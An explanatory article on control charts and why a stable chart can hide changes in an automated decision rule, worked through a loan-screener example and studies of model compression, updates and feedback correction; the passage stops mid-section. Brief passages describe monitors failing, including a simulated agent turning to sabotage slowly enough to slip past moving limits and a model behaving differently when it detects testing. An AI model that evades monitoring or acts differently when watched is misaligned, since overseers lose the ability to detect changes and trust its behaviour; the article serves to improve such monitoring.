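# Why a stable control chart can mislead when an automated system changes how it decides

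## What does a control chart test?

A control chart plots a measurement from a process over time, with a centre line at its usual average and two limits that mark how far it normally varies. Factories have used control charts for a century to notice when a machine or material has changed, and researchers now propose them for monitoring AI systems after release. Statisticians call a process "in control" when its chart is stable, which is a much weaker claim than the phrase makes in everyday use.

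Suppose an automated screener handles 1,000 loan applications a day and approves about 60% of them. Its decision rule, which maps each application to a yes or a no, may be a page of code or a model trained on past loans. Nobody at the lender rereads every application to check the rule, but the lender does have the daily approval rate, which was 61.2% on Monday, 58.9% on Tuesday and 57.1% on Wednesday. Is Wednesday's rate worth investigating?

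### Common causes, special causes and the limits

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how to answer questions of that kind. According to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, he sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum of May 16, 1924. The chart is based on a distinction between two kinds of causes of variation. Common causes are the many small influences that are always present, such as day-to-day changes in how many people with thin credit histories apply. Special causes, also called assignable causes, come from outside that routine, such as a broken feed from the credit bureau or a faulty software release, and someone can often find and remove them. Bell's engineers had already noticed that adjusting a process after every poor result made its output more variable, so they needed a rule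 for when to leave it alone.

The rule depends on an estimate of normal variation, which comes from a reference period called Phase I. The analyst collects past data, computes trial limits, investigates the points outside them, drops those with a known special cause and computes the limits again. Live monitoring, called Phase II, begins after that. Dudley and Michelson (2026), in *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now*, a blog post from the statistical software firm JMP, suggest collecting around 30 samples across realistic conditions. They warn against discarding unusual points that have no known explanation, because unexplained variation is also part of the process. For the lender, that means about a month of daily samples, including paydays and holidays.

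The limits usually stand three standard deviations either side of the average. For a proportion, the standard deviation follows from the binomial distribution, the same one that governs coin tosses. With an approval rate of 0.6 and 1,000 applications it is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1000) ≈ 0.0155,

or 1.55 percentage points. Three of those make 4.65 points, so the limits are about 55.4% and 64.6%. Wednesday's 57.1% is inside them, and the lender can leave it alone.

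Shewhart justified setting the limits at three standard deviations with a loose bound, Chebyshev's inequality. Under it, no more than a ninth of the points from a stable process can fall outside the limits, whatever the shape of the distribution. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) describes a tighter justification that soon became common. If the plotted figures are independent and follow a normal distribution, only about 0.3% fall outside. The normal distribution is a good approximation to the approval rate of 1,000 independent applicants who all have the same chance of approval. Real applicants differ in their chances, and if the mix of people who apply changes from day to day, the true spread is wider than 1.55 percentage points and the binomial limits give too many alarms. One remedy, which the paper credits to the statistician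 Donald Wheeler, is to calculate the limits from the observed day-to-day variation. The rest of the loan example keeps the simpler binomial limits.

A chart's performance is usually measured by its average run length, the average number of plotted points before it signals. When the process is stable, every signal is a false alarm. Under the normal approximation, the chance of a false alarm on any given day is 0.0027, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 days, and the lender should expect roughly one false alarm a year. After a real change, the average run length is the average delay before the chart signals, so shorter is better. Narrower limits reduce this delay but make false alarms more frequent. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that most research sets the average run length for a stable process at 200 or 370 by convention, and argue that it should depend on the costs of false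 and missed alarms.

### Small shifts that last

A three-sigma chart is good at detecting large jumps but not small ones. If the true approval rate moves from 60% to 62% and stays there, most days still fall well inside the limits, and it takes more than three weeks on average before a day falls outside them.

Run rules, the oldest remedy, flag patterns that would be unusual in a stable process even when no single point is. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) lists the Western Electric rules of the 1950s: two out of three successive points beyond two standard deviations, four out of five beyond one, or eight in a row on the same side of the centre line. A given set of eight days would all fall on one side of 60% by chance about once in 128 tries, so a lender with such a run has some reason to suspect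 a lasting shift. Each added rule can also raise false alarms, and Chang and Ghafariasl conclude that the operator's judgement remains essential.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures so that they cannot hide behind one another. Each day the analyst expresses the approval rate as a number of standard deviations above the average, subtracts an allowance, and adds the result to a running total that may never drop below zero. A second total does the same for departures downward. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics text, sets the allowance at half the shift that the analyst wants to catch quickly. Take a lasting rise of one standard deviation, to about 61.5%. With an allowance of 0.5, the total grows by half a unit on an average day, and it reaches a decision limit of 5 in about ten days. In a stable process the allowance keeps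 pulling the total back toward zero. SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a software manual, quotes a 1976 estimate that a CUSUM designed for a shift of this size finds it about four times as fast as a Shewhart chart. The run lengths in JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance* agree with that. Applied to the loan screener they give:

| True approval rate | Average days to a signal, three-sigma chart | Average days to a signal, CUSUM |
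|---|---|---|
| 60% (no change) | 370 | 465 |
| 60.8% (half a standard deviation) | 155 | 38 |
| 61.5% (one standard deviation) | 44 | 10.4 |

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart gets a similar result by plotting a weighted average of all the data so far. The newest value has a fixed weight, and older values count for progressively less. Weights between 0.15 and 0.25 are typical, according to *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025). Averaging cancels much of the daily noise, so the limits can be far tighter. With a weight of 0.2, the smoothed approval rate has a third of the original standard deviation, and its three-sigma limits are about 58.5% and 61.5%. If the approval rate moves to 62% and stays there, the smoothed rate passes the upper limit in about a week. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend running a plain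 three-sigma chart beside a CUSUM or EWMA chart, because the plain chart is better at detecting a large shift or a single abnormal day.

All of this assumes that the limits stay fixed. Many programs recompute them with each new point unless the user fixes them, and Dudley and Michelson compare the result to a thermostat that redefines "comfortable" at every reading while the room slowly heats up. In their example, a process runs steadily for 24 samples and then becomes more erratic. Recalculated limits widen along with the data and give no alarm even 25 samples later, whereas limits fixed after sample 24 reveal the change almost at once. The loan screener can drift in the same way. Suppose its approval rate rises by 0.02 percentage points a day and the centre line is the average of the previous thirty days. On any given day the rate is then only about 0.3 points above the line, a fifth of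 a standard deviation, and alarms are hardly more frequent than in a process that has not moved. After a year the screener approves 67% of applicants, which is above the fixed upper limit of 64.6%.

Limits sometimes need to change. When a deliberate change has a known effect, Dudley and Michelson would move the centre line by the size of that effect. If the effect is unknown, they would go back to a short reference period and set new limits. Zwetsloot and colleagues add a regular check on whether the original model of the process still fits. It matters that a person decides on the reset and can give a reason for it.

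### What "in control" asserts

To say that a process is in control is to claim that the charted statistic, here the daily approval rate, has the same distribution as in the reference period. NIST calls a process out of control when the analyst rejects the assumption that current data come from the same population as the data used to set the limits. A chart without a signal therefore shows only that the analyst has not rejected this assumption. The screener that moved to 62% counted as in control for about three weeks, although its approval rate no longer had the reference distribution during that time.

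A control chart tests only the statistic it plots. An approval rate, for example, is the number of approvals divided by the number of applications. If the old rule approved 600 people and a new rule approved a different 600 from the same applications, the rate would be the same.

A process can be in control without meeting its specification. NIST says that "in control" means only that a process is predictable in a statistical sense, and it has a page on processes that are in control but unacceptable. A lender that has money for 550 loans a day but steadily approves 600 has a stable chart and is over budget every day. A process can also go out of control and still meet its requirements. Engineers measure the room between a stable process and its requirements with a capability index, which is the width of the permitted range divided by six standard deviations. If the lender could accept any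 approval rate between 45% and 75%, the index would be 30/9.3, or about 3.2, and the rate could set off the alarm for weeks without doing any harm. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore favour wider control limits for highly capable processes, so that signals have some practical importance.

The phrase also does not imply that anyone is controlling the process. NIST uses "process control" only for actively changing a process in response to monitoring. Chang and Ghafariasl prefer the name "statistical process monitoring" because a chart cannot restore a process; operators and engineers have to do that.

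### Proposals to chart AI systems

A chart tests one statistic, so the first question about any proposal to chart an AI system is which statistic it would plot. There are broadly three candidates: the system's inputs (for the lender, applicants' incomes), its outputs (the approval rate), and its error rate (the share of approved loans that go bad).

A clear early example of control charts applied to a model's inputs is *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), by Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They used the charts to detect when a model built for one kind of medical image starts to receive another, such as a knee X-ray sent to a model for chest X-rays. They reduced each image to a list of numerical features, measured how far those features lay from the average of a reference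 set, and plotted the distances on three-sigma and CUSUM charts. In a simulated clinic with 100 chest X-rays a day, the share of wrong images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, and the method caught the rise within two days with few false alarms. But the model doesn't produce its inputs, so a chart of them can stay flat however the model changes.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat inputs and performance as separate questions. They cite a review finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after release, and they describe current checks as manual and sporadic. They propose formal hypothesis tests, which are closely related to control charts. One test compares the data before and after deployment, and another checks whether accuracy has dropped by more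 than a preset tolerance. They also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients.

*Out of Control* (2025), a paper on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as intended), lists statistical process control on output distributions among the ways to monitor a model at run time. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, goes further and treats the trustworthy use of language models as a problem of statistical process control. Each completed exchange with a model would yield a score, and an alarm would go off when a statistic built from the scores crosses a threshold. The score might reflect refusals, unequal treatment of groups, or errors, such as the rate of fabricated statements or how often people correct the model. Xie states that no universal score exists, so whoever sets up the chart must make the hardest choice, which score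 to use.

Xie also co-wrote *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), which proposes control charts for software agents that reorder stock in supply chains. The charts would track what the paper calls decision stability, for instance the variance of an agent's orders relative to the variance of customer demand. A rise in that ratio is the classic symptom of a supply chain that overreacts to small changes in sales. A breach of the limits would switch the agent to a conservative ordering policy, and persistent breaches would require human authorisation.

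Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, chart answers to a fixed set of questions instead of everyday output. They simulated a handful of language-model agents that learn from one another, asked them the questions at every step, and reduced the answers to one number for the whole group. The correct answers to some questions changed over time, so a healthy group had to keep learning. With limits fixed early on, this learning repeatedly set off false alarms. The advice to set limits once and keep them therefore suits a milling machine better than it suits these agents. Limits that moved with recent results stopped the false alarms but missed an agent that turned to sabotage slowly enough, so neither choice of limits is safe for a system that is supposed to change.

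Charts of errors come closest to showing what most people want to know, but the errors are hard to get. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that methods based on error rates capture a drop in performance directly but depend on knowing the right answers. The lender learns which loans were bad months or years after approving them. A statistical paper, *An Adaptive Sampling Framework*, applies one-sided EWMA charts to a model's residuals, the gaps between predicted and actual outcomes, to detect problems confined to one region of cases when few outcomes are known. Another, *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025), addresses where to set the limits when the chart tracks how well the model still fits newly labelled data.

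The most recent proposal concerns AI systems that write clinical notes. Clinicians cannot read every note, so a second AI system, called a judge, grades them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that clinicians audit a random sample of cases and that a CUSUM chart track how often they disagree with the judge. Charting the judge's own scores would be less work, but it could miss omissions. The paper cites a study in which researchers deleted a fact from a note and tested whether judges of eight designs could tell which version was complete. The judges did barely better than guessing. The paper gives the example of a note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Such omissions could become more common while the judge's scores hold steady, and only the clinicians' review would reveal the change.

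## How can a decision rule change without moving the chart?

Suppose that half of the lender's applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and that the screener has been approving 60% of each group. Overnight, the lender installs a new version that approves 80% of salaried applicants and 40% of self-employed ones. On an average day, with 500 applications from each group, the old version approved 300 from each. The new one approves 400 salaried and 200 self-employed applicants, so the total is still 600.

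At least 200 of the 1,000 decisions are now different. To get from 300 salaried approvals to 400, the new version must approve at least 100 people whom the old one would have refused. To get from 300 self-employed approvals to 200, it must refuse at least 100 whom the old one would have approved. The total could be as high as 800, because the new version may also reverse decisions in the opposite direction within each group. For instance, it could approve the 200 self-employed applicants whom the old version would have refused and refuse the other 300.

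### The distribution of the daily count

An unchanged average does not guarantee a calm chart, since a wider spread would also push points past the limits. In this example the spread is unchanged too, provided that applicants arrive independently of one another. Consider the next application to come in, which is equally likely to be from either group. Under the old version its chance of approval was 0.6. Under the new version it is

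½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6.

Each application is the same weighted coin toss as before, so the number of approvals among 1,000 follows the same binomial distribution, with the same average and standard deviation. A day with 571 approvals is just as likely as before, and so is any sequence of daily counts.

This settles what any chart of the daily count can do. A chart, however elaborate, is a procedure that takes the counts so far and returns either a signal or no signal. If the counts have the same distribution under both versions of the screener, the procedure returns a signal equally often under both:

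P(signal | new rule) = P(signal | old rule).

The right-hand side is the false alarm rate. The three-sigma chart therefore still signals about every 370 days, and the CUSUM chart also signals at its old rate. Narrower limits would increase the number of signals equally before and after the change. Even with a century of daily totals, a statistician could only guess whether the lender had switched versions.

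Now suppose that the lender processes exactly 500 applications from each group every day. The mix of applicants no longer varies, and the variance of the total is the sum of the variances of the two groups. Under the old version that is 500 × 0.6 × 0.4 for each group, or 240 altogether. Under the new version it is

500 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 500 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 80 + 120 = 200.

The standard deviation falls from 15.5 approvals to 14.1, or from 1.55 percentage points to 1.41, because the number of approvals varies less at an approval rate of 80% than at 60%. The limits at 55.4% and 64.6% are now about 3.3 standard deviations from the average, so the chart gives a signal about every 980 days instead of every 370. A manager who counts signals would conclude that the process had improved, although the change altered at least a fifth of all decisions.

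### Insensitivity and blindness

A chart can miss a change for two different reasons. One is insensitivity, which means that the change alters the distribution of the charted statistic too little to show up soon. For example, if the approval rate rises from 60% to 60.8% and stays there, the chart takes months to detect it, while a CUSUM chart takes weeks. More data or a better chart solves this problem.

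A control chart cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of the plotted values exactly as it was. With independent arrivals, the new loan rule leaves the distribution of total approvals unchanged, so detecting it requires a new measurement. If the lender had plotted the approval rate of salaried applicants alone, the rate would have jumped from 60% to 80%. For 500 applicants, the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, so the jump is about nine standard deviations and the chart would almost certainly have signaled on the first day.

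When the lender fixes the numbers at 500 from each group, the chart is merely insensitive, since the spread of the daily totals has fallen by about 9%. A second chart that tracked the spread would detect this, but a fall of that size would take around 600 days to reach three standard errors. Even then, the lender would learn only that its daily totals had become less variable, not that self-employed applicants were being turned away.

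Insensitivity and blindness both appear on the chart as a run of ordinary points. To tell them apart, someone has to know how the system and the charted statistic are built, and work out from that which changes would leave the statistic's distribution unchanged.

More sophisticated monitors can miss changes too. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster predicts y from x. The monitor scores each new observation by how typical its y is for its x, and a running statistic grows when the distribution of scores departs from what an unchanged process would give. At first x and y both averaged zero, and the best forecast of y was half of x. When both averages moved to 2, y became too high for its x and the statistic passed 10²⁵⁵. In a second run the averages moved further, to 20 for x and 10 for y, but the statistic did not grow, because the best forecast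 of y was still half of x and the scores had the same distribution as before. This happened even though the old and new data were completely separate on a plot. Adding a measure of how far each observation lay from the old averages revealed the change.

The forecaster in that example came to no harm, because the forecasts were as good after the change as before it. The lender's finance department is similarly unaffected, because it needs to know only how much money to have ready each day, and the total is enough for that. A chart's failure to show a change matters when the change affects something people use the chart to monitor. It would matter to anyone using the total to check how the lender treats self-employed applicants, because the total doesn't show that.

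Charts of a system's inputs cannot show a change in how those inputs relate to outcomes. Suppose that applicants' incomes and credit histories keep the same distribution, but their link to repayment changes, perhaps because higher rents make a given income go less far. Any statistic computed from the incomes and histories alone will also keep the same distribution. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test of this argument in two areas of risk decision. When only the relationship changed, every monitored figure stayed exactly the same in every time window. Although the rule itself did not change in this case, the lender still has a stable chart and a rule that no longer does what it used to do.

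### Five routes to a silent change

The loan example shows one way for a rule to change silently. There are at least five:

- Changes in different groups or kinds of case offset one another in the charted total.
- The rule changes in some quality that nobody charts.
- A person or device downstream corrects the output before anyone measures it.
- The rule changes only for cases that are not now arising.
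- The system itself influences the figures that people use to judge it.

Offsetting changes also occur in real systems. Developers often quantize a language model, storing its internal numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) gave quantized and unquantized models the same questions, designed to elicit stereotypes about different groups. Averaged over all the models, quantization barely altered the share of biased answers about short people (down 1.1%) or men (up 1.6%). In quantized versions of one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% and those about men rose by 7%. A single bias score that pools the groups would show little of this.

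A screener could approve the same people as before but offer them smaller loans, and the approval rate would not show the change. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026) describes a less visible case, in which models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures were compressed. It examines the gap between each model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". In one model, LLaVA, compression to 4 bits moved this gap further than compression to 8 bits did, yet only 265 of 9,000 answers changed. A chart of the answers would have shown little change. The scores still matter because a later change can more easily flip an answer with a narrow gap.

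Later corrections can hide a change in the decision rule for as long as they keep up with it. A loan officer who quietly overrides the automated screener's worst refusals keeps the final approval rate steady, and a feedback controller does much the same for a machine.

A change can also have little effect until the mix of applicants changes. Suppose the new version refuses anyone whose last employer has gone bankrupt. In a boom, this applies to almost nobody and the approval rate stays at 60%, but in a recession it may apply to thousands. The same can happen without anyone writing such a rule. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a comparison of two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions for every person in the data. Gender influenced the decisions of one, while the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. A lender that swapped one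 for the other would see no difference as long as gender and finances were related in new applications as they had been in the old ones. The two models could disagree about applicants who didn't fit that pattern.

Finally, a system may affect the figures plotted on the chart. A lender sees repayments only from people it approved, so wrongly refusing good borrowers does not add to its count of bad loans. A model that can detect that it is being tested may also behave differently during the test.

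### Equal accuracy, different people

Accuracy is the headline figure in most of the evidence on how much a rule can change in practice while that figure stays the same. Developers usually check accuracy before they replace one model with another. If the old model was wrong about 300 people in 1,000 and the new one is wrong about a different 300, a chart of errors stays flat, as the chart of loan approvals did.

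Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) made an early attempt to measure this in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*. They use "predictive multiplicity" to mean that several models are about equally accurate but give conflicting predictions. In one small example, 100 people are described by two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. A simple scoring rule, which adds up weighted points and applies a cut-off, must get at least one of the four combinations wrong. There are four best rules, each wrong about a different combination. All four are 75% accurate, and any two of them disagree about 50 of the 100 people.

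Two of those rules also return "yes" for the same number of people. One does so only for the 25 who have just the first feature, and the other for the 25 who have just the second. A lender could replace one rule with the other and approve an entirely different set of people without changing its approval rate or accuracy.

There is a limit to how far this can go. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements cannot exceed the errors of both models added together. If the deployed model has error rate R, and the replacement's is higher by at most ε, the share of decisions that differ is at most

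R + (R + ε) = 2R + ε.

If a screener is wrong 1% of the time, replacing it with an equally accurate one can change at most 2% of its decisions. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the replacement can change up to 60%. Stable accuracy is therefore more reassuring for a very accurate system than for one that does poorly at a hard task, such as predicting what people will do years from now. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that because equally accurate systems can decide the same case differently, individuals cannot learn from overall accuracy how well a system handles their own cases. It suggests that auditors might measure this disagreement, called predictive multiplicity, directly.

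Marx and colleagues then examined eight sets of US records on whether defendants or released prisoners were rearrested or failed to appear in court. For each set, they found the most accurate linear scoring model and searched for competitors whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher. They used optimisation to find the competitor that disagreed most with the best model, so the search was exhaustive in principle. In data on COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool, the best model was wrong about a third of the time, and one competitor gave a different prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people, at least one competitor gave a different prediction from the best model. Across the eight sets, that share ranged from 4% to 53%.

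Those figures are worst cases, found by a deliberate search. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 models in a more ordinary way, by varying the settings of a standard method, the COMPAS figures fell from 17% and 44% to 7% and 10%. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, with records of about 17,500 releases. They found that similarly accurate models agreed with one another much more than they would in the theoretical worst case. Equal accuracy therefore allows a large change in decisions but does not show that one has happened, and the size of the change for a given replacement has to be measured.

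### Flips in compressed models

Compressing a language model can change many of its answers while barely changing its accuracy, even though nobody intends compression to alter the model's decisions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models from the Llama 2 and Yi families, now several generations old, with their compressed versions on the same questions. Developers at the time judged compression mainly by whether accuracy on standard tests held up. Six compression methods changed accuracy by 0–2% on seven tests, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

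In the general sense, a flip is any case that receives a different decision after a change, including a move from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues left out these wrong-to-wrong moves. Including them on the multiple-choice tests would have raised their figures by another 20–40%.

The gains and losses roughly balance because compression changes wrong answers more often than right ones. If it changed answers at random, accuracy should fall, since a question with four options has three ways to make a right answer wrong and only one way to make a wrong one right. But compression adds small errors to the model's probabilities, and these can reverse the order of its top two options only when the margin, the gap in probability between them, is small. Margins tend to be small where the model is wrong. For the largest Llama 2 model, the average margin on one test was 0.76 for right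 answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, and one form of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. Somewhat more than a third of the changes to wrong answers land on the right option, which is enough to offset most of the losses.

The compressed models did worse on other tasks. When GPT-4 graded open-ended conversations, the largest Llama 2 model's score fell by about 5% under most of the methods, and when the researchers read the responses themselves, they found that the 4-bit version often ignored instructions. They treat flips as a warning that a model has changed, which may or may not matter for a given use. They concede that accuracy alone may be enough if a lender's daily work closely resembles the test. That is reasonable for average performance, but it does not help an applicant whose answer has changed.

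Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied models that do something much closer to loan screening. Cloudflare's Clef models choose one option from a fixed list, such as which of 77 requests a bank customer is making. The study gave 31,275 public questions to the larger model and to four compressed builds of it, and split the changed decisions by their effect:

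| Compressed build | Decisions changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

The Q4_K_M build is the closest of the four to the original in accuracy, with a net loss of six right answers, but it changed nearly four times as many decisions as the Q8_0 build. Anyone who wanted to disturb customers as little as possible would have picked the wrong one of these two builds by comparing accuracy alone.

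More data would not solve this problem for an accuracy chart. Accuracy fell by six answers in 31,275, or about 0.02 percentage points. To establish a fall that small at three standard errors, an operator would need some 30 million fresh questions, which would take around 90 years at 1,000 a day. Even then, the operator would know only that accuracy had fallen by 0.02 points, not that 3.2% of decisions had changed.

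Some decisions change even when nobody has changed the model. Restarting the same build on the same server software can alter the order of the arithmetic, which can flip a few close decisions. On 2,400 questions, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that each restart flipped between 0 and 22 of the larger model's decisions, depending on the build and the software. Compression to 4 bits flipped 84 or 136 decisions on the same questions, so restarting doesn't explain most of those flips.

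The flips were concentrated among close calls. For the Q4_K_M build, 89% of them fell on the 17.7% of questions where the original model gave its preferred option a probability below 0.7. Random flips in such cases are arguably less troubling, because a borderline applicant has no strong claim to one answer over the other. But the loan rule in the opening example changed systematically, against the self-employed, and a change like that can reach beyond borderline cases. Compression can also affect groups differently, as the opposite shifts for short people and men show. Hua and colleagues examined 50 compressed models, and even where the overall bias score showed no significant change, 13–14% of answers flipped on two multiple-choice tests. The figure was 21% for open-ended conversations, although a second model graded those, and it over-reported changes on some of the tests.

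### Flips after an update

A new version of a model can be better on average and still be worse on many particular cases. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1, 2,000 difficult multiple-choice questions ten times each, to separate lasting changes from the luck of a single answer. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but 11.0% of the questions improved by more than a set threshold and 10.3% worsened by more than that threshold. Accuracy improved in economics, law and psychology and declined in physics.

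The threshold is loose for questions of medium difficulty. It flagged any question where the number of right answers in ten tries changed by at least two, and a model that gets a question right half the time will differ by that much between two sets of ten tries about half the time, even without an update. But the median change among the flagged questions was five in ten, which chance rarely produces. So results on about a tenth of the test changed by a wide margin, some up and some down, while the overall score rose by 1.6 points. These were small models with 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier.

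Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, asked whether an operator could tell in advance which correct answers an update would make wrong. They examined six updates across four families of small models, and every update raised average accuracy. On a set of 500 short programming problems, the older versions in five of the updates solved between 121 and 296, and their successors failed on 17 to 40 of the problems that the older version had solved. No warning sign worked across all tasks and updates. The new model's confidence in its own answer was the best one on multiple-choice questions. It worked less well for programs, because a model can be confident in fluent code that fails. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same answer helped more often there.

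Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old version. That repaired some of the losses but gave up some of the new version's gains. Of three updates they discuss in detail, only one came out clearly ahead, by 1.8 points. An operator still has to run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers to find out which decisions an update has changed.

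## Why does automatic correction hide a fault?

Suppose the loan screener approves 580 of the day's 1,000 applicants and a loan officer reverses 20 of its refusals, so the lender approves 600 in all. After a faulty update, the screener approves only 520, but the officer reverses 80 refusals, so the lender still approves 600. A chart of final approvals stays flat, while a chart of the officer's overrides would show a fourfold rise.

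Factories, aircraft and heating systems contain feedback controllers, which make corrections like these all the time. A feedback controller is a device or program that adjusts a process to keep its output on target, and each adjustment is a control action. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2013) gives room thermostats, cruise control and the regulation of body temperature in mammals as everyday examples.

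A feedback controller repeatedly measures the output, compares it with the target, and changes its control action in the direction that should narrow the gap. It can do this without information about what pushed the output off target. A thermostat reacts in the same way to a candle beside it, a crowd in the room or warm weather, because it senses only its own temperature. Controllers therefore cope well with causes that nobody foresaw, but they can also keep compensating for a fault that nobody has noticed.

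### A shift that fades within four points

A model in Tsung (2001), in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, makes it possible to follow the numbers. The output error at each step is the previous control action plus a disturbance, which stands for everything else that pushes the output off target:

eₜ = xₜ₋₁ + dₜ.

Here e is the output error, x the control action and d the disturbance. Suppose that the controller subtracts half of each error from its control action:

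xₜ = xₜ₋₁ − ½eₜ.

In this example, one unit is the normal standard deviation of the output. The control action averages zero until a part breaks and permanently raises the disturbance by 2 units. The first output after the break is 2 units too high on average, so the control action moves to −1. The next output is then 2 − 1 = 1 unit too high on average, and the control action moves to −1.5.

| Point after the break | Mean output error | Mean control action after it | Chance that the output is outside three-sigma limits |
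|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.75 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.25 | −1.875 | 0.4% |
| Much later | 0 | −2 | 0.3% |

If the points are independent, the chance of at least one signal in the first four is

1 − 0.841 × 0.977 × 0.994 × 0.996 ≈ 0.19,

or 19%. After that, the chart signals little more often than it would if nothing had broken. The average run length is about 300 points, compared with 370 for a process with no fault at all. On a process with the same scatter and no controller, every point would have a 15.9% chance of falling outside the limits, and the chart would signal after about six points on average.

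A CUSUM chart of the output doesn't help much either. It is designed to detect lasting shifts, but the output shifts only temporarily, even though the disturbance lasts. With the allowance of 0.5 from the loan example, the errors in the table would raise the chart's running total by only about 2 before it fell back, which is below the decision limit of 5.

This controller uses integral control, which means its control action is proportional to the running total of past errors. The total can settle only when new errors average zero, so a stable loop keeps adjusting until they do. Tsung calls the short period before then a "window of opportunity" for detecting the fault from the output.

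A fault that develops slowly may not create such a window. Suppose a tool wears and the disturbance grows by 0.1 units per point. The controller is always slightly behind, so the mean output error settles at 0.2 units, and a three-sigma chart signals about every 310 points. Meanwhile the control action moves by 0.1 units per point until it reaches a physical limit, such as a fully open valve. If that limit is −5, the controller reaches it after about fifty points. The output begins to drift only after that, and its average takes about another thirty points to pass the three-sigma limit.

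### Where the shift goes

The first equation also shows where to look for the missing shift. Moving the control action to the other side and taking averages gives

mean output error − previous mean control action = mean disturbance.

After the break, the mean disturbance is 2, and the output minus the control action always equals 2. The difference is 2 − 0 at the first point, 1 − (−1) at the second, 0.5 − (−1.5) at the third, and so on. As the shift fades from the output, the same amount builds up in the control action. Similarly, Tsung finds that with the best possible controller for one common class of disturbances, the variance that disappears from the output reappears in the control action.

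Someone who has recorded both the output and the corrections can work out what the output would have been without correction. Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control* (1992) for a General Electric process that made a polymer resin in batches. The target viscosity was 100 units, and the operators changed the amount of catalyst from batch to batch to stay near it. The researchers estimated how much each gallon of catalyst raised the viscosity, then plotted what the viscosity from one reactor would have been with a constant 50 gallons. The plot shows viscosity dropping sharply at batch 84.

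This method's weak point is its estimate of the correction's effect. The plant's rule of thumb was that a gallon of catalyst added 0.75 units of viscosity. The first statistical estimate was about 1.1, and after more data the researchers settled on 1.5. For a batch with four extra gallons, the rule of thumb gives an effect of 3 units and the final estimate gives 6. The unpredictable variation between batches had a standard deviation of about 2.8 units, so the choice of estimate alone could shift a batch's calculated value by more than one standard deviation.

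*Statistical Process Monitoring and Feedback Adjustment* (Box and Kramer, 1992) discusses separate rationales for monitoring a process and for adjusting it. A chart prompts someone to find a root cause and remove it, whereas a controller counteracts the cause and leaves it in place. Vander Wiel and colleagues cite the control engineer John MacGregor, who in 1988 compared automatic control to "bandaids that hide things" in need of repair. But a controller is sensible when the cause is impractical to remove, such as natural variation in crude oil. Vander Wiel and colleagues recommend running the controller and also charting the system that contains it, so that people still look for the causes that can be removed.

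The controller has to suit the process, though. If the disturbances are independent from one point to the next, yesterday's error contains no information about today's, and correcting for it only adds noise. Subtracting half of each error would then raise the output's variance by a third, which is the effect Bell's engineers had noticed.

### Causes that leave no correlation

When something goes wrong with an output, a natural way to look for the cause is to check which other measurements rise and fall with it. Kennaway shows that good control can defeat this method. In one simulation, a disturbance added directly to the output, and an integral controller worked against it. The disturbance varied over about a second and the controller needed only about a hundredth of a second to respond. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were:

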